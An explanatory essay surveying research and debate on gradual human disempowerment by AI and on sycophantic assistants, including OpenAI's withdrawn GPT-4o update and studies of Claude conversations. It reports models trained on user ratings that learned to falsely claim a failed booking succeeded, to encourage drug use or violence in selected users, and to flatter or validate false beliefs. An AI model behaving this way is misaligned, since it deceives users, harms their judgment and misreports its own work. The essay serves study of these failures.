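Suppose a minister lets an AI system draft regulations because it is faster, a company lets one choose suppliers because it saves money, and a viewer lets one pick films because the picks are good. All three get what they want, and at first any of them could easily stop. Twenty years later, the ministry has no officials who understand the regulations and the company has no experienced buyers, so anyone who wants to change course has to ask the AI systems how to do it. Nobody chose this outcome, and many people would have rejected it on reflection.

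Unlike Christiano's 2019 story, the one told by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require intent alignment to fail. Each assistant may be doing exactly what its user wants, and the harm comes from the combined effect of millions of such requests.

Much of the argument does not depend on preferences. Competition would push firms and states to automate even if everyone involved thought carefully about the distant future. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them, however wise they are. AI that serves the preferences people would have after careful reflection would therefore leave these pressures in place, unless it also helped people coordinate against them.

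Short-term preferences matter most in culture and in everyday decisions to delegate, but they can also affect competition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams are more efficient but their output departs from human values, important work could drift away from those values while people still do some of it.

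### Would aligned assistants warn people?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the most debated objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubted that the paper's scenario is plausible if developers can align each AI system with the person it serves at little extra cost. People would ask their AI systems where a proposed way of running a company or government would lead, and if it would leave humans with no power, they would choose something else. Greenblatt thought self-interest would be enough to make them do this, because shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their power. In an earlier debate, Christiano had similarly suggested that AI chief executives aligned with their shareholders would notice if things were going badly for humans in the long run and coordinate to prevent it.

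One of the paper's authors agreed that this was a good objection, and replied that the outcome depends on how hard it is for people to coordinate. Things may be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Kulveit questioned whether AI systems would serve individuals at all, since companies and states develop and deploy most of them. He thinks that even prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. He imagined an AI telling a user that avoiding disempowerment would require massive government reform, then politely declining to help because destabilizing the government is illegal, and offering mental health advice instead.

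In another reply, Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not create wisdom from nothing. People's preferences conflict. For example, someone may want a good future but also want not to think too hard about a cherished belief. An AI that obeys the second wish is still following that person's preferences, even if the result is disastrous. Developers could make the AI favour the preferences people would endorse on reflection, but Byrnes noted that the AI would then be changing its users by design, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that they stay in charge. He was undecided about how serious this was, but it is a difficulty for Christiano's 2017 proposal, which relied both on the short-term preferences users would have on reflection and on users remaining in control.

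A defender of the paper described two competing teams of people and AI. Each week, team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same thing, provided that its humans stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will probably be A, whose humans no longer run it. Greenblatt answered that B's AI could seek power in the same way while still letting its humans decide what the resources are eventually used for. Keeping those humans alive would take very few resources, so B would have almost a 50 percent chance of winning.

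If alignment is still unsolved, B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposed that B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months, that B spends one month on safety work, and that this work has a 50 percent chance of success. B then stays ahead in a third of cases and has aligned AI in half of those, so its chance of winning with its humans in control falls from one half to one sixth. This is a serious loss, but it happens once. Greenblatt thought the disagreement was about whether safety work sets B back once or slows it permanently. A permanent handicap, even a small one, would compound week after week, as the paper's argument requires.

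Greenblatt shows that good advice would remove much of the danger, but he assumes such advice will be available. Whether a policy will leave people in control in 20 years may be inaccessible in Christiano's sense, and even an intent-aligned AI could get it wrong. One commenter, explaining what he took to be Kulveit's view, said commercial incentives may produce AI that is superhuman at many tasks but lacks the abilities needed for problems that are hard to learn from training data. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit lists leaving the problem to future aligned AI among the ways people avoid engaging with the argument.

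A commenter on another post, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thought that corrigibility, in a stronger sense than Christiano's, would solve the problem. Such corrigibility would help people reverse a mistake once they had agreed to do so. But a company whose AI accepts every correction still has to decide whether to make one that would put it behind its rivals.

### Who would keep the wealth and power?

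The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sets aside the danger of misaligned AI and accepts that states could neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need. But it finds little reason to think that the leaders of the few dominant states and AI companies would lose power too. The danger it sees is that a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital would end up with most of the power. Another critic, writing on LessWrong, noted that shareholders already profit from companies whose workings they barely understand, and asked why voters would not elect a politician who promised to feed people instead of building monuments to AI.

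Feeding everyone would be affordable, since one participant put the current cost at around 1 percent of GDP, and that percentage would fall as the economy grew. Maintaining today's living standards would cost far more, and someone would have to be willing to pay for it. If most people lost their wages, they would need either to own shares or to have a government willing to tax AI companies on their behalf, and the paper gives reasons to doubt that governments would stay willing.

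Owners might also lose their share of the whole economy, which Kulveit argues is hard to keep while technology is transforming it. His co-author David Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. That wealth went to other people, though, so the example shows that a particular elite can lose its position but is little evidence about whether humans as a whole would.

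The critics therefore seem right that the paper does not show that all humans could be disempowered without some failure of alignment. But if a few hundred people kept control of the AI systems, almost everyone else would still have lost the ability to steer society or reverse its mistakes, and would depend on the goodwill of rulers they could not remove. In an early exchange about the paper, a co-author conceded that it should perhaps have included deliberate power grabs, but thought that slow change makes it hard to distinguish grabbing power from pursuing growth to avoid falling behind.

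### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that scenarios of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive. Jedlička notes that the feedback in the 2025 paper only makes things worse, whereas new technology has historically also provoked organised opposition. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. More recently, screenwriters have bargained and gone on strike over AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

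Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly, so he thinks a single, global, gradual loss of control is unlikely. He also thinks fear of advanced AI could redirect its development before the technology arrives, and he calls such a shift a "social singularity".

This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to contain it. Their second claim adds a reason for pessimism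 that Jedlička does not answer. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. Screenwriters could bargain in 2023 because studios still needed scripts from them, and they would have much less leverage against a studio that didn't. To work, resistance probably has to come while people's labour is still valuable.

If countries diverge in the way he describes, those that protect human roles would give others an example to copy, but they would also come under pressure from countries that automate faster.

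### Control without controlling the machines

People may not need to direct AI systems to get what they care about. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer with a good harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook, so control over the crops is not enough. People can also lose control over a less important goal while keeping it over a more important one. For example, a city might have no say in how an AI system routes its food deliveries but still be able to make sure everyone eats.

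They name four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system that people rely on must also have goals that fit well enough with people's own.

This framework is useful because it shows that handing a task to a machine is not in itself a loss of control. But it doesn't show that people would keep control in the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, where all four requirements are under threat. If AI systems supply the news, people may not sense a problem. If their labour has no value, they have fewer ways to intervene. Chin and colleagues stress that AI can cause people to lose control through disruption alone, without gaining any control itself, and that this can happen with AI far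 below superhuman ability.

Culture also complicates the definition. If AI companions and tailored media gradually led people to want only what AI systems readily provide, people would still set and achieve goals. But they would remain in control only if they could form different goals and act on them.

### Remedies

The paper proposes measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of economic activity that AI systems carry out. Governments could limit AI influence by requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people. They could also strengthen human influence with faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research on aligning whole societies as well as individual AI systems. They admit that "no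 one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

Most limits on AI would slow growth or weaken a country against its rivals, so the competition that causes the problem also discourages those limits. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* adds that the paper's framework assumes institutions healthy enough to notice and correct a gradual loss of control. If public understanding has already declined too far, voters and officials may fail to recognise the problem or to agree on a response. Greenblatt also doubted the remedies, because he considered misaligned AI and human power grabs the more plausible dangers and thought most of the paper's measures would do little against them.

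One participant in the LessWrong discussion had spent two years asking people at the major AI companies what a good future with advanced AI would look like, and reported that almost none had thought about it in any detail. The closest thing to a plan was a checklist by Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, which contained almost nothing about power, the state or the role people would play. The reply was that the companies "don't really have plans", and that careful thinking about such a future is hard to do and to check.

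## What assistants that please users do to their judgment

An assistant trained on people's approval may learn to give answers that please users but leave them worse at judging for themselves. Much of the argument so far depends on this step, which researchers can now observe. The best-known sign is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when that makes its answers less accurate.

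### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

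OpenAI gave more detail a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this explanation an early assessment, so the ratings are a likely contributor but not a proven sole cause.

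The decision to release the update also relied on users' approval. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed this, and it sided with the users. It has since promised to add such tests, to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The episode fits Christiano's account of how a proxy fails. It also fits Donald Hobson's reply that people will catch crude failures early, since OpenAI noticed this one within days.

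A less visible failure might have lasted longer. Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted encouragement.

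When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved normally with everyone else. Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. Filtering out bad conversations with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so their experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it. The GPT-4o update was a later, milder case involving ratings from real users. Its sycophancy was noticeable in ordinary use, whereas harm limited to 2 percent of users would be much easier to miss.

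### Distortion in real conversations

The largest study of real use is *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments are not their own, or their actions go against their values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland, their value judgments by pressuring them to rank economic needs above the environment, or their actions by drafting a public comment for them that misstates their position.

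A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could cause one of these distortions. They had Claude models rate this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

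Of the three kinds of distortion, severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

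Claude confirmed users' existing suspicions more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did in these conversations. For example, it agreed with users who suspected that relatives and intelligence services were conspiring to stalk them, and the users then built on the confirmation. Other users asked who was right in a quarrel and accepted Claude's verdict that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some had Claude write their romantic messages word for word.

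The researchers also found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 percent, but none of value judgments. Some users had ended relationships or lost money because of beliefs that Claude had validated. The percentages are probably too low, because each transcript covers a single conversation and people who regret taking advice may never come back to report it.

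To look for a trend, the researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. Users also raised more personal topics, but the rates rose within those topics too. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Or, as models made fewer plain errors, fewer people may have submitted ratings to complain about them. Personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the sample, which could produce a rising trend even if neither Claude nor its users had changed their behaviour.

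### What users approve of

The same ratings show that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having adopted a value judgment or taken an action that was not their own. But where they showed signs of having adopted a false belief, approval was still above average.

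The low ratings are less informative than they look because the researchers often identified those cases by expressions of regret, and someone who has just told Claude "it wasn't me" is unlikely to give a high rating. The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying, because people can't regret a mistake they haven't discovered. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites further evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. The ratings still do not prove that distortion itself earns approval. People who come for validation may rate more generously, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful answers.

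Developers also seldom train on raw ratings alone. They often train a preference model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as a reward. The researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favours answers that could disempower users. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited such an answer, for example by asking Claude to make a moral decision for the user, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each 32 times, and the researchers had the preference model choose the best answer from larger and larger batches. If it favoured disempowering answers, they should have made up a larger share of its choices as the batches grew, but their share stayed roughly level.

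This result counts against the idea that approval-based training always pushes assistants toward weakening users' judgment. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset what users' ratings alone would reward. But the model did not steer Claude away from disempowering answers either. The prompts were artificial and the grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect. Together with OpenAI's account, the result suggests that user ratings push assistants toward pleasing answers and that other signals can limit this if developers give them enough weight.

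Anthropic was studying its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same conversations, which are private. But the researchers published their prompts and rating scales so that others can apply them to other assistants.

### Does sycophantic advice change people?

Observational data can't show whether sycophantic answers worsen people's judgment, so researchers have also run experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also sided with the user in 51 percent of cases in which a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

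In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that researchers had set up either to endorse what the participant had done or to disapprove of it. People who talked to the endorsing AI rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as 9 percent better and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on them. Some participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair".

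Cheng and colleagues had no neutral AI for comparison, because participants tended to take neutral answers as agreement. The results could therefore mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. If criticism accounts for much of the difference, the experiment is also evidence that an AI can improve people's judgment. Of the participants who received critical advice, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 50 percent of those who received flattering advice.

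Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral AI, and found smaller effects. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic AI blamed the other person in a conflict no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than those who talked to a neutral one. The main study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group did not become less intellectually humble and spent as much time with other people. But they were less satisfied with those encounters (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and they came to feel almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives.

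The study found little sign that three weeks of flattery directly weakened people's judgment, but it did find a small change in how they saw the friends and relatives who might otherwise correct them. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether such effects grow or level off over months or years.

In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. This group said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version were more likely to call its advice objective. A developer who recorded only which version people chose would miss this difference.

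### Persuasion and accuracy

The first row of Christiano's table of easy and hard goals contrasts persuading people with helping them work out what is true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines how models' accuracy changes when they try to persuade people. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in the experiments, and most of them discussed a political issue with a model that was trying to change their mind. The researchers then checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

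In one method, which closely resembles choosing the highest-rated draft, a second model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would move the participant's opinion, and the chatbot sent the reply with the largest predicted effect. With open models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Instructing a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence also made it more persuasive, but only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

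The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the versions that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Accuracy seems to have declined because nothing rewarded it, like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

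The trade-off did not appear in every case. Training open models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness about the same. Across all the experiments, 81 percent of claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded models for changing people's opinions, not for winning their approval, and did not test whether participants ended up with truer beliefs.

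Conversations with an AI can also correct beliefs, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Their case was easier than most personal advice because the researchers could choose beliefs that evidence already contradicted. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether a particular user should quit a job.

### Better feedback and written standards

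Developers could also ask for ratings later. A user who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess by sounding optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, removed the incentive to do this by simulating the outcome of the user's action and showing it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. They trained small shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated user. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to users fell. One assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer required, though neither did. With ratings based on simulated outcomes, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

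They then tested the assistants on 200 people, who rated them from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. The benefit score is −1 for a product that fails the requirements, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price.

| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | Benefit | Regretted the choice |
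|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one served people much better. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters when the outcome is easy to check, as a screen's resolution is. For the career decision, a simulation would have to predict the user's next two years. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant at least has no incentive to distort a simulation that does not depend on its answer. However, a simulation cannot supply facts that its model doesn't have. Waiting for real outcomes would not always help either, since in *Who's in Charge?* many users who had acted on false beliefs still held them.

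Another remedy is to supplement ratings with a written standard of behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but it did not prevent the failure because OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy before launch.

Anthropic has since found that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2026). After Anthropic added training data on personal guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in a stress test on relationship advice, and it improved in other areas too. Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy once they measure it. Christiano expected this kind of repair, and how well it works depends on whether the classifier detects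 the subtler cases.

### When people want to defer

Some users may want to hand over a decision. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and it does not count deference as disempowering in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and someone who relies on GPS loses little by never learning to navigate by the stars. A person who hates writing condolence letters might, after long reflection, still want an AI to draft them. Treating every such request as a failure of judgment would replace the user's values with the researcher's.

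The researchers consider deference disempowering when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that conflict with the person's own values. Some users discovered such a conflict themselves, including those who sent messages Claude had written and then wished they had trusted their own intuition. For most of the others, a transcript and a thumbs-up are not enough to show whether they would still want to defer on reflection. The researchers suggest interviewing users, following them across many conversations, and having assistants check in with them periodically. If people still chose to defer after such a check, that would be better evidence of what they want than a rating given right after an answer.
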